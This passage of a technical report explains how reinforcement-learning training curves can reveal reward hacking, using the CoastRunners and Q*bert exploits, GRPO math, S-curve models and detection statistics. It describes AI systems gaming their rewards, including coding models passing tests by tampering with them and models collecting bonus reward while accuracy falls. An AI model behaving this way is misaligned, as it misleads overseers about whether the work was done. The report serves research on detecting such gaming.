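# How training curves reveal that a learning system has found an exploit

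## What a training curve records, and what counts as an exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives it a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Sometimes the system finds a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the task, the simulator or the grader, rather than by doing what the designers intended. Such a behaviour is an exploit, and researchers call learning it reward hacking. Developers usually follow training on a graph of average reward over time, called the training curve. An exploit may show up in this curve before anyone has seen the behaviour. A developer with many systems in training cannot watch every attempt, so it matters how reliably the curve indicates an exploit.

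*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a standard example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the players' aim and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle there, timing each pass to knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

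Nine years later, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled Amodei's delight at the boat ("It explains the safety problem") and argued that a language model trained to maximise a rough correlate of helpfulness is in the same position as the boat. The comparison holds as far as the training procedure is concerned.

### The training loop

The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In each training cycle, the agent plays the game using its current policy, and the software records the attempt as a rollout, also called an episode. The software adds up the rewards in the rollout to get the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly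 below one for every step of delay. An update then adjusts the policy's numbers so that actions that led to high returns become more probable, and the next cycle starts with the updated policy.

Language models go through the same cycle with text in place of steering. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for them, the software samples a batch of prompts, has the model write a group of answers to each, and scores every answer. As Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets out, it then compares each answer's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the rest of its group:

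advantage of answer *i* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The formula does not depend on how an answer got its score, so a program that passes its tests by tampering with them is reinforced as much as one that passes by solving the problem.

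A run is one complete training process. Runs with identical settings still differ when they use different seeds, the random numbers that fix the network's starting values and the chance events during training. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a training algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each run to one animal, since nobody would judge the subspecies from a single rat in a maze. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with only the seed changed. The researchers split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two average curves differed so much that a standard statistical test indicated they came from different methods.

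### What the curve plots, and what it hides

A training curve normally plots average return against training time. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library, each point is by default the mean over the last 100 episodes, according to the library's *Logger* page. For language models, Hugging Face lists the average reward, the reward from each scoring function, and the spread of rewards within groups.

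An average can hide an exploit while it is still rare. Suppose that finishing the race as intended scores 100 points and circling the lagoon scores 120. If the system circles in 5 of every 100 rollouts (a prevalence of 5 percent), the curve shows an average of 101, and ordinary noise would easily hide the 1-point difference. The highest return in the batch would reveal the exploit at once, but the standard curve doesn't plot that number.

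Smoothing removes more detail. Many developers follow their runs on the dashboards of W&B, where the default smoothing method is a moving average in which the weight of earlier points decays exponentially. In the simplest version of that method, with a weight of 0.9 on the previous smoothed value, a sudden step from 0 to 1 appears as 0.1 at the first point and does not pass 0.5 until the seventh, so an abrupt change looks gradual. W&B also offers methods that average over points on both sides of each moment, which make the rise appear to begin before the step. The raw values stay visible as a faint line unless the user switches them off.

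Drawing the graph can also lose information. W&B's optional fast mode plots 1,500 randomly chosen points, and the company warns that it sometimes drops spikes. The default mode divides the time axis into buckets and keeps each bucket's highest and lowest values, but it draws the main line through the last value and doesn't shade the range between the extremes unless someone turns that on.

Averaging over several runs is the most drastic of these operations. If ten runs each jump at a different time, their mean climbs gently; if only one of the ten jumps, the mean rises by a tenth of the jump. Patterson and colleagues give a case in which the mean return over 1,000 runs was about −425, although most runs ended near −450 and a minority near −250, so the average described hardly any of them. In another of their examples, about 5 percent of runs failed badly, and a researcher who made ten runs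 had a 60 percent chance of seeing no failure. More runs make the average more precise. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, the uncertainty bands overlap across most of training with 3 seeds and narrow considerably with 20. But even a precise average can hide an exploit, because exploits occur in particular runs and rollouts.

### Proxy reward, intended goal and held-out measure

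The reward that training optimises is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the designers want. In CoastRunners, the proxy was the game score and the intended goal was to finish the race well. A held-out measure scores the intended goal, and training never uses it as reward. In CoastRunners, this measure could have been the share of races finished. It might be a set of hidden tests for a coding model or an independent judge for a writing model.

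A separate evaluation is a held-out measure only if its scoring rule differs from the one used in training. Stable-Baselines3 logs an evaluation reward apart from the training reward, but if the same rule produces both, a boat circling the lagoon scores equally well on each. The library also logs a success rate, but only when the programmer has written a rule defining success. Someone has to code the intended goal before any curve can show a departure from it.

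*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, even though the proxy omits the kitchen.

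That second proxy is an exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions can avoid all reversals only if one of them is constant and so expresses no preference. By their definition, almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable. But the definition concerns what is possible and assumes nothing about the path training takes, so we have to observe a given run to learn whether it reaches a policy that the proxy overrates.

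Observers must also agree on what counts as an exploit. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 cases in which a system satisfied the letter of its objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. The researchers place such cases on a spectrum with welcome surprises, such as the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished experts, and concede that no objective test separates the two. The reward does not distinguish them either. Whether a behavior is an exploit depends on the designers' intention, which a training curve does not record.

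### Three signals and a check

Three features of training records can suggest an exploit: a jump in reward, a score above what the task should allow, and a gap between the reward and a held-out measure. These features differ in how much a developer must know beforehand.

To recognise a jump, the developer needs only the unsmoothed values and a sense of how much the reward usually changes between updates on that task. Because these requirements are so minimal, a jump is the easiest signal to set off by accident. A newly found exploit or a newly found legitimate skill can spread quickly, because each rewarded success makes the next more likely. Patterson and colleagues plot a single agent learning a small maze. Its curve starts just below 0.2 after a lucky early success, is at zero during one very long attempt, and ends near 0.85, although the agent used no exploit.

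The same maze shows how a score ceiling works. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by 0.99 per step, so the agent's final routes of 15 to 17 steps return between 0.84 and 0.86. If the maze has no shorter route, a return of 0.95 would mean that the agent had arrived in about five steps, presumably through a wall. To use a ceiling, the developer must know the highest score that honest behaviour can reach, whether from arithmetic, the rules or physics. Human performance is a poor substitute, since trained agents often beat people fairly. In CoastRunners, comparing the agent's score with the maximum for completing the course gave much stronger evidence of an exploit than its 20 percent lead over human players. A ceiling also can't reveal an exploit that scores less than the best honest behaviour.

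To detect a gap between reward and actual performance, the developer needs a held-out measure that is more reliable than the reward, taken often enough and on enough examples. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, describes a search agent whose reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. The reward combined credit for a correct answer with bonuses for behavior such as citing evidence and working efficiently, and the model collected the bonuses. The reward curve had no jump and no impossible score. A small test would have missed the decline too, because by Verma's figures, accuracy is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way when measured on 36 questions, compared with 4.4 points on 500.

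The usual dashboard for language models shows the reward and the policy's distance from its starting point. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that neither curve reveals this kind of failure, so detecting it takes a separate evaluation. But production systems rarely have an evaluator that is both available during monitoring and accurate enough to serve as ground truth, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

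A gap can also have causes other than an exploit. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) treats a run as healthy when training and held-out scores level off together, and as reward hacking when the held-out score fails to keep pace. This use of the term is broader than the one in this report, because a model that had only memorised its training problems would show the same gap even if the grader had no flaws. Verma found that the curves in his runs lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 training steps, so a brief disagreement between two curves may be only a delay.

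None of the three signals identifies the behaviour. To identify it, somebody has to review recorded rollouts, such as videos of the boat or transcripts of a coding session. The reviewer must know what the intended behaviour looks like and must sample enough recordings from the right stretch of training. If 5 rollouts in 100 contain the exploit, a random sample of ten will miss it about 60 percent of the time. Sampling from the highest-scoring rollouts improves the odds of finding the exploit when it scores higher than the intended behaviour.

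### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a warning with an exploit behind it, a false alarm is a warning without one, and a miss is an exploit that drew no warning. A claim of reliability needs all three counts, as an early example from weather forecasting shows. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley issued tornado forecasts for regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page by an Australian weather research centre, reproduces his record. He had 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses, and he correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times. Counting both kinds of correct forecast, he was right 96.6 percent of the time, but a critic pointed out that he would have been right 98.2 percent of the time if he had never forecast a tornado.

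The three counts are more informative. Hits and misses give the detection rate, which was 55 percent for Finley, who caught 28 of 51 tornadoes. Hits and false alarms give the false alarm ratio, which was 72 percent. DTC's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a guide from an American forecast-testing centre, combines all three in the critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, or 23 percent for Finley. A bad detector can look perfect if any one count is missing, because a detector that always warns never misses and one that never warns raises no false alarms.

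The fourth count, of correct silences, is often impossible to determine. Glahn (2005) notes that nobody knows how many times forecasters were right not to issue a tornado warning, because it is unclear what counts as one occasion. Training has the same difficulty, because a quiet run might count as one correct silence or as one for each of its thousands of steps. The other three counts can be determined if someone establishes whether an exploit was present without relying on the warning. If developers inspect only the runs that triggered a warning, they will not find the exploits the warning missed.

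The evidence for these counts is very uneven. Mathematical work on learning explains why the signals should arise and when they should fail to, but it provides no counts. Case reports from developers are mostly hits, with an occasional miss such as Verma's, because people write up the exploits they find and seldom report false alarms. CoastRunners doesn't qualify as a hit for the jump signal, because OpenAI published the final score comparison and a video but no training curve, so we can't tell whether the score rose suddenly or gradually as the system learned the lagoon exploit.

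Controlled experiments can supply all three counts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an automated judge and tracked a clean judge's score alongside the reward. They used a written rule to date the onset of hacking, the step at which it counts as established, because they argued that judging noisy curves by eye is not reproducible. The drawback of such control is that the experimenters chose the exploit. Repeated runs of one set-up with different seeds also show how often an exploit appears and how widely its onset varies.

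## Theory: why a newly found exploit can make the reward jump

Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so an exploit that appears by chance in a few rollouts can become more common, slowly at first and then fast enough to raise the average reward within a short stretch of training. A model with one variable, the exploit's prevalence *p*, is enough to estimate how long this takes, how far the reward curve rises and when the rise becomes visible.

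### The S-curve

Suppose a policy chooses between an exploit and its ordinary behaviour, and the exploit always earns more by the same margin. Evolutionary game theory describes such a contest with the replicator equation, which *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) gives for two strategies. In the terms used here, it reads:

growth rate of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (payoff of the exploit − payoff of the ordinary behaviour)

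*p* grows slowly near 0, where there are few exploiting rollouts to reinforce, and near 1, where there is little ordinary behaviour left to replace. With a constant payoff difference, the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise by the same amount *s* at every step, so *p* plotted against time traces an S-curve.

Some training algorithms behave this way, at least in idealised form. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) relates policy training to a standard step-by-step version of the equation. In that version, each update multiplies an action's probability by *e* raised to the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two actions have fixed values, the ratio of the better action's probability to the worse one's therefore grows by the same factor with every update. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the same pattern in a continuous-time version of PPO,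 a widely used training algorithm.

If *s* = 0.1, an exploit that starts in 0.1 percent of rollouts reaches 1 percent after 23 steps, 10 percent after 47 and 50 percent after 69. For about two thirds of the time it takes to reach 50 percent, it appears in fewer than one rollout in ten, and its effect on the average reward is usually too small to notice. It then climbs from 10 to 90 percent in only 44 steps. An exploit that starts ten times rarer follows the same curve 23 steps later, so its jump is delayed but just as steep. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report on planted exploits by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes the same pattern of late but similar take-offs.

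But *s* depends on the whole training set-up, so the starting prevalence alone does not predict the onset. In the *SimHack* coding experiments (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach a 50 percent hacking rate. Changing the learning rate or task order also moved the onset for the same starting model.

### How high the jump is

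If ordinary rollouts return *R* on average, the exploit returns *R* + *Δ*, and a fraction *p* of rollouts use the exploit, the mean return is *R* + *pΔ*. The curve therefore rises by *Δ* in total once every rollout uses the exploit. If *p* grows logistically at rate *s*, the curve is steepest when half the rollouts use the exploit, and the mean return then rises by *sΔ*/4 per step.

In the boat race example, finishing scores 100 points and circling the lagoon scores 120. If ordinary returns have a standard deviation of 30 points and each value on the curve averages 512 rollouts, that average has a random error of about 1.3 points. The exploit adds at most 0.5 points per step, so no single update shows a jump. The mean gains 16 points over the 44 steps in which the share of rollouts that circle rises from 10 to 90 percent, but such a steady climb looks like ordinary learning. If circling scored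 only 2 points more than finishing, the whole rise would be hard to distinguish from noise.

An exploit that earns only a little extra reward also tends to spread more slowly, because *s* in the replicator equation is proportional to the difference in reward. With a tenth of the extra reward, an exploit spreads a tenth as fast and raises the mean reward a tenth as much, so the maximum slope of the reward curve is a hundredth as large.

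With pass/fail grading, the more often a model already passes, the less an exploit can raise its reward. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, a program earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or fooled the tests. Such an exploit can raise the pass rate by at most 30 percentage points if the model already solves 70 percent of its tasks, and by at most 5 points if it solves 95 percent.

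Exploits can also displace correct answers while the reward rises only slightly. Suppose the share of accepted answers goes from 90 to 95 percent, and the share of hacks among them goes from 10 to 50 percent. Correct answers then fall from 81 to 47.5 percent of the total, while the reward curve rises slightly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that idealised training on a fixed grader produces rising reward and falling correctness exactly when, at some moment, the shift towards hacks removes more correct answers than the growth in acceptance adds. They attribute the shift to two effects. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a growing share reinforces itself. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make hacks more or less likely relative to correct answers,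 depending on how the network generalises.

The size of the jump also depends on how many environment copies allow the exploit. Suppose a simulator runs 4,096 copies of a game in parallel and the exploit occurs in one of them. Circling the lagoon would then raise the mean by 20/4,096, or about 0.005 points. Even an exploit that scored 400 would raise it by only 0.07 points, against a random error of about 0.5. If every copy allows the exploit, this single occurrence is the start of the S-curve, and at *s* = 0.1 the exploit takes 83 steps to reach half of the rollouts. But if the exploit depends on a fault in that one copy, its prevalence never exceeds 1 in 4,096 and the mean stays flat for the whole run.

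### Which statistic moves first

In the same batch of 512 returns, the maximum, the variance and upper quantiles such as the 99th percentile can respond earlier than the mean.

The batch maximum and variance react before the mean when the exploit scores far more than ordinary play. Suppose it scores 400 in the boat race. A single exploiting rollout then raises the batch maximum from about 190 to about 400. It also raises the variance by about a fifth, roughly three times its usual sampling error, but raises the mean by only 0.6 points, less than half its sampling error. If 0.1 percent of rollouts use the exploit, 40 percent of batches contain at least one of them, so the maximum and the variance will probably react within the first few steps. The mean takes about 22 steps to rise by twice its sampling error.

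The 99th percentile begins to move when prevalence passes 1 percent, around step 23, and the 95th percentile follows around step 40. Upper quantiles therefore respond no sooner than the mean in this example. However, one unusual rollout cannot move them, whereas a single lucky game or logging error can set the maximum. The maximum becomes less reliable as the number of copies grows, because 4,096 games offer more chances for a fluke than 512.

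When circling scores 120, the maximum, the upper quantiles and the variance also fail to reveal the exploit. A return of 120 is well inside the ordinary range, so the maximum does not change and the upper quantiles barely shift. The exploit adds *p*(1 − *p*)*Δ*² to the variance, which is at most 100 on top of the existing 900. This increase of at most 11 percent is less than twice the sampling error.

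When rewards are pass/fail, as in many coding and mathematics tasks, the maximum, quantiles and variance of the returns add no information to the mean. If every return is 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 as soon as any attempt passes, and the mean determines both the quantiles and the variance.

A peak in variance comes too late to serve as an early warning, because the *p*(1 − *p*) term in the variance formula is largest at 50 percent prevalence, when the mean is rising fastest. Prime Intellect observed this after secretly rewarding a small language model for using the word "silver". The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of when the word reached half of the answers and stayed at or above that level, at prevalences between 34 and 58 percent. The variance had been near zero beforehand and fell back towards zero once nearly every answer contained the word. An early warning would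 have to use the first rise in variance, and the researchers could isolate that variance only because they knew which word they had rewarded.

### What GRPO does with a rare success

GRPO, the algorithm for language models introduced above, divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. This gives great weight to a rare success. Take 16 answers to one prompt, of which 15 fail and earn 0 while one succeeds and earns 1:

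- The mean is 1/16, so the successful answer lies 15/16 above it.
- The standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16) = √15/16.
- The advantage of the success is (15/16) / (√15/16) = √15, or about 3.9.
- Each failure gets −1/√15, or about −0.26.

If the success had earned 100 or 0.01 instead of 1, the numerator and denominator would have changed by the same factor, and the advantage would still be √15. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by 15 instead of 16, gets 3.75.) So when all other answers score the same, an exploit that earns a tiny reward is reinforced as strongly as one that earns a huge reward. The height of the jump still depends on the size of the reward, so an exploit that earns 0.01 can spread as fast as one that earns 1 but raise the curve only a hundredth as much.

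*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a formula that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. This constant shrinks the advantage when reward differences are extremely small. The advantage is also small when an exploit scores only slightly better and the other 15 answers earn varied rewards, because the variation increases the standard deviation. Finally, the advantage shrinks as the exploit spreads. With 8 successes in 16 answers, each success has an advantage of 1, and with 16 successes the advantage is zero.

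How this changes the S-curve also depends on the method used to update the policy. Plain gradient ascent, the simplest method, changes a behaviour's score in proportion to how often the policy already produces it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the result resembles the replicator equation but doesn't match it, while a modified method, natural gradient ascent, does. For two behaviours, the log-odds under plain gradient ascent grow in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny for a rare exploit. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly compensates. Under the growth law that Rad and colleagues derive for an error-free grader, *p* changes in proportion to *p*<sup>1.5</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>1.5</sup>, so the log-odds grow in proportion to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*).

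The table compares the three rules, with each scaled so that the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step at 50 percent prevalence.

| Learning rule | Growth of the log-odds | Steps from 0.1% to 50% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | constant | 69 | 44 |
| GRPO, by the law of Rad and colleagues | proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 316 | 53 |
| Plain gradient ascent | proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) | about 2,530 | 66 |

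The visible part of the rise takes about the same time under all three rules, but the flat phase before it varies enormously in length. The simple S-curve therefore probably understates how long an exploit can stay hidden in a GRPO run and how sudden its appearance will look after the flat phase.

These equations treat growth as smooth and certain, but whether a rare behaviour spreads depends on luck. If no answer in a group succeeds, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Rad and colleagues point out that a behaviour with zero prevalence stays at zero. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) show how uncertain the early stage is in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on a text puzzle in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the agent should switch to another. When the models rarely tried switching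 at first, they learned it for none of the nine test rules in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in only 19.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, calculated before training. About 10 such groups gave a run a 10% chance of learning to switch, 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. The researchers warn that these thresholds are specific to their puzzle. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a lone success extra weight, but it did not help in this case and raised the number of groups needed by about half. This may be because their optimiser already rescales updates.

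Rewarded behaviour also doesn't always take over. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes training examples on which a model kept earning some reward but never improved. Many developers penalise the policy for drifting from its starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with such a penalty and finds that the success rate after each round is a function of the previous rate and the starting model's rate. A success rate that changes in this way can settle below 100 percent, which would make the jump even smaller.

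### Honest discoveries follow the same equation

These derivations apply whether or not the designers intended the behavior. The prevalence *p* could be the share of games in which a boat circles a lagoon or the share of programs that use a correct new algorithm. The main objection to treating a jump as evidence of an exploit is therefore that legitimate improvements can also cause jumps, and there are well-documented cases of this.

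The clearest examples of a sudden jump in reward come from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write programs for factory puzzles in a newly invented language. The untrained model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing at first, because every attempt in each group failed. The researchers instead began by rewarding the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

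In another experiment, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to 70 percent. The trained model also solved 60 to 70 percent of several kinds of test problem that combined skills it had practised only separately. The same type of grader scored training and test problems, so they could conceivably share a flaw. But a program had to reproduce the positions from a physics simulator, and a trick would be unlikely to carry over to new combinations. A developer who treated every jump as an exploit would have raised a false alarm in both experiments.

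The researchers could see these jumps because they trained on narrow families of problems. They note that in a large mixed collection, easy problems obscure progress on a few hard ones. Mixing problems this way hides jumps from exploits as well as from legitimate discoveries.

Theory predicts when the reward should jump without an exploit. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that learns to chain many small reasoning steps and is rewarded only for the final answer. When the training problems increase gradually in length, progress on shorter ones makes slightly longer ones learnable, and the reward climbs steadily. When there are large gaps in length, the reward stays on a plateau until the model can learn the next group of problems, and then it jumps. Models trained to multiply numbers of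 various lengths showed a similar contrast. The theory assumes that accidental shortcuts almost never produce the right answer, so exploits play almost no part in the jumps it predicts. It also suggests that a jump is more suspicious when the tasks increase gradually in difficulty than when there are large gaps between them.

Jumps without an exploit also occur outside language models. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents learning to navigate to a goal moved at random until they first happened to reach it, then improved steeply. The length of the flat period varied randomly between agents and did not affect how they learned afterwards. Abrupt gains can appear even when there is no reward to exploit. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose scores on two multiple-choice exams jumped during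 its initial training on text, before any reinforcement learning. The scores stayed around 27 and 26 over the first trillion tokens (pieces of text), then rose to about 36 and 33 within the next 200 billion, although the mixture of training data had not changed. The developers could not explain the rise.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DeepMind's agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it and remove bricks from the back. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) praises this as a surprisingly far-sighted strategy, and Discover's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* reports that it appeared after 600 episodes. Like the CoastRunners boat's manoeuvre in the lagoon, the tunnel was unexpected and brought in points unusually fast.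 But it was a legitimate strategy, because clearing bricks is the purpose of Breakout, whereas hitting targets was not the purpose of the boat race.

Later studies examined how Breakout agents learn to tunnel. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), a network learned to recognise the ball, then the paddle, and only then developed long-term strategies such as tunnelling. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues compared copies of an agent saved during training and found that its estimates of future reward came to depend on the corner where it tunnels. *ToyBox* (2018) casts some doubt on how general the skill is, because agents facing a nearly finished tunnel kept hitting the ball to their habitual spots, wherever the gap was. But a fixed habit that clears the wall still achieves the game's goal. Kumaran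 and Hassabis published final scores without a training curve, so, as with CoastRunners, we can't tell whether discovering the strategy made the reward jump.

### What the shape of a curve can tell

Moya and colleagues prove a formal version of the objection. They consider a grader that accepts every correct answer and may also accept some wrong ones, and a monitor with access to the complete training record, including the prompts, answers, rewards and the policy's internal numbers. Training depends only on which answers the grader accepts, so the record has the same probability distribution whether all accepted answers are correct or some of them are hacks. Any monitor that relies on the record alone, however detailed, therefore raises alarms equally often in both cases, which means its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

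The theorem describes a worst case, in which the monitor knows nothing about the task except the grader's verdicts. Developers usually know more. They may know the highest score that honest play can reach, or recognise a wrong answer when they read it. They can use either kind of knowledge to tell exploits from honest discoveries, which they cannot do from the shape of the curve alone. A flat curve also does not rule out an exploit that adds little reward, occurs in few environments or replaces answers that already passed.

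The height of a rise in reward gives the product *pΔ*, so a gain of 10 points could mean a behaviour worth 10 extra points in every rollout or one worth 100 in a tenth of them. The maximum and upper quantiles can help distinguish these cases. The duration of the rise helps estimate when the behaviour first appeared. If the climb from 10 to 90 percent took 44 steps, the S-curve implies that the behaviour was at 1 percent about 24 steps before it reached 10 percent. The GRPO law implies an even earlier date.

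Researchers can also use the model to choose which recordings to inspect. Halfway up the rise, half of the rollouts contain the new behaviour, so a random sample of ten will include at least one example 99.9 percent of the time.

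## Case reports: scores higher than the task should allow

The height of a score can sometimes distinguish an exploit from a legitimate discovery, which the shape of a reward curve cannot do. In 2018, a program playing the Atari game Q\*bert scored nearly a million points, when the best earlier result was about 24,000.

### A million points in Q\*bert

The player in Q\*bert hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing the colour of every one. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that tries random changes to the whole network instead of reinforcing individual actions. Each iteration has four steps:

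1. The software makes 798 copies of the current network and adds random noise to each copy's 1.7 million adjustable numbers.
2. Every copy plays one episode.
3. The software ranks the copies by score and keeps the best 50.
4. It averages those 50, giving higher ranks more weight, and the average becomes the next network.

The researchers' weighting formula gives the top copy about 8 percent of the weight and the fiftieth almost none. Only rank matters, so a copy that happens to score a million points changes the next network no more than one that wins by ten points.

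The researchers did three training runs, each equivalent to five hours on 800 processors. They tested each final network on 30 episodes, starting each episode with a random number of idle moves to vary the games. One network averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. After one hour of training, no run had averaged more than 8,000.

The high-scoring network had found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and points accumulated rapidly until the episode reached its time limit. The researchers could not explain why. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who breed programs by artificial selection, adds that the game's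 counter stops at 99,999 and rolled over many times. The original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know of the bug either.

A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that the network's scores fell into two separate groups. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that it scored low in 22 of its 30 test episodes, which leaves eight that used the bug. Suppose each of those eight scored *H* and each of the others scored *L*. Then:

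- standard deviation = (*H* − *L*) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 0.442 × (*H* − *L*), so *H* − *L* is about 979,000
- mean = *L* + 8/30 × (*H* − *L*), so *L* is about 2,100 and *H* about 981,000

Two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the fit alone is weak evidence. But the value of *H* agrees with the researchers' separate statement that the bug yields close to a million points, and 2,100 is a plausible score for a game that goes wrong early.

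The averages hide most of this. The mean of the three runs is about 95,000, although none of them scored close to that, and eight of the 90 episodes account for 92 percent of it. The training curve was not much better at showing the exploit, because each point was based on only two episodes played by the current network. With the final network, there was a 54 percent chance that neither episode would trigger the bug, which would put the point near 2,100. If one episode triggered it, the point would be near 490,000, and if both did, near 981,000. The researchers also filtered out noise before plotting. The highest score among the 798 copies would have revealed the exploit far more reliably. If only one copy in a hundred had triggered the bug, that maximum would have shown it in more than 99.9 percent of iterations.

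Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe an agent that repeatedly jumped off the platform to lure an enemy to its death. They report that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points for a new one, whereas Lehman and colleagues report that the game failed to count the lost life. If this behaviour occurred in either of the two lower-scoring runs, comparing the scores with the old record of 24,000 would not have revealed it.

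Whether the million points were a failure depends on what the researchers wanted. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing search methods, so they list the discovery of bugs among their contributions. Krakovna and colleagues likewise say that using a loophole shows ingenuity when the aim is to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given score, and is a fault only when someone wants the task itself done.

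### What a broken ceiling proves

The new Q\*bert score was suspicious because it beat the old record, but that could not show that anything was wrong, since a system can beat a record legitimately. Exceeding other kinds of ceiling is stronger evidence of a problem.

| Ceiling | Example | What a higher score proves |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof or physical law | The shortest time in which a chip can do a given number of operations | The measurement is wrong, or the limit rests on a false assumption |
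| Maximum that the scoring rule permits | 100 tests passed out of 100 | The scoring code is faulty or the system has tampered with it |
| Record set by people or earlier systems | 24,000 points in Q\*bert | The system is doing something new, which may be legitimate |

The CoastRunners score belongs in the middle row if we count only the points available for completing the course.

People often mistake a strong intuition about the best possible score for a real limit. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that earned reward for following a trail of nutrients and lost some for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense the end of the trail, so the researchers assumed that even the best would overshoot by one step and pay a small penalty. But one organism got a perfect score by evolving a step counter and stopping exactly at the end. In another case, a system learned to route signals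 using fewer rules than seemed possible. The researchers suspected a bug and tested the solution on every possible input. It was correct on all of them because it used the order in which the software evaluated its rules. Flagging either result as an exploit would have been a false alarm, because nobody had proved the supposed limit.

A score far above earlier results is a good reason to look for an exploit, but it doesn't prove there is one. When Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, some scored almost ten times better than before. They were tall poles that kicked off and somersaulted, which raised the foot that the software used to measure the jump. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often a record score comes from an exploit.

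### An aircraft that stops without force

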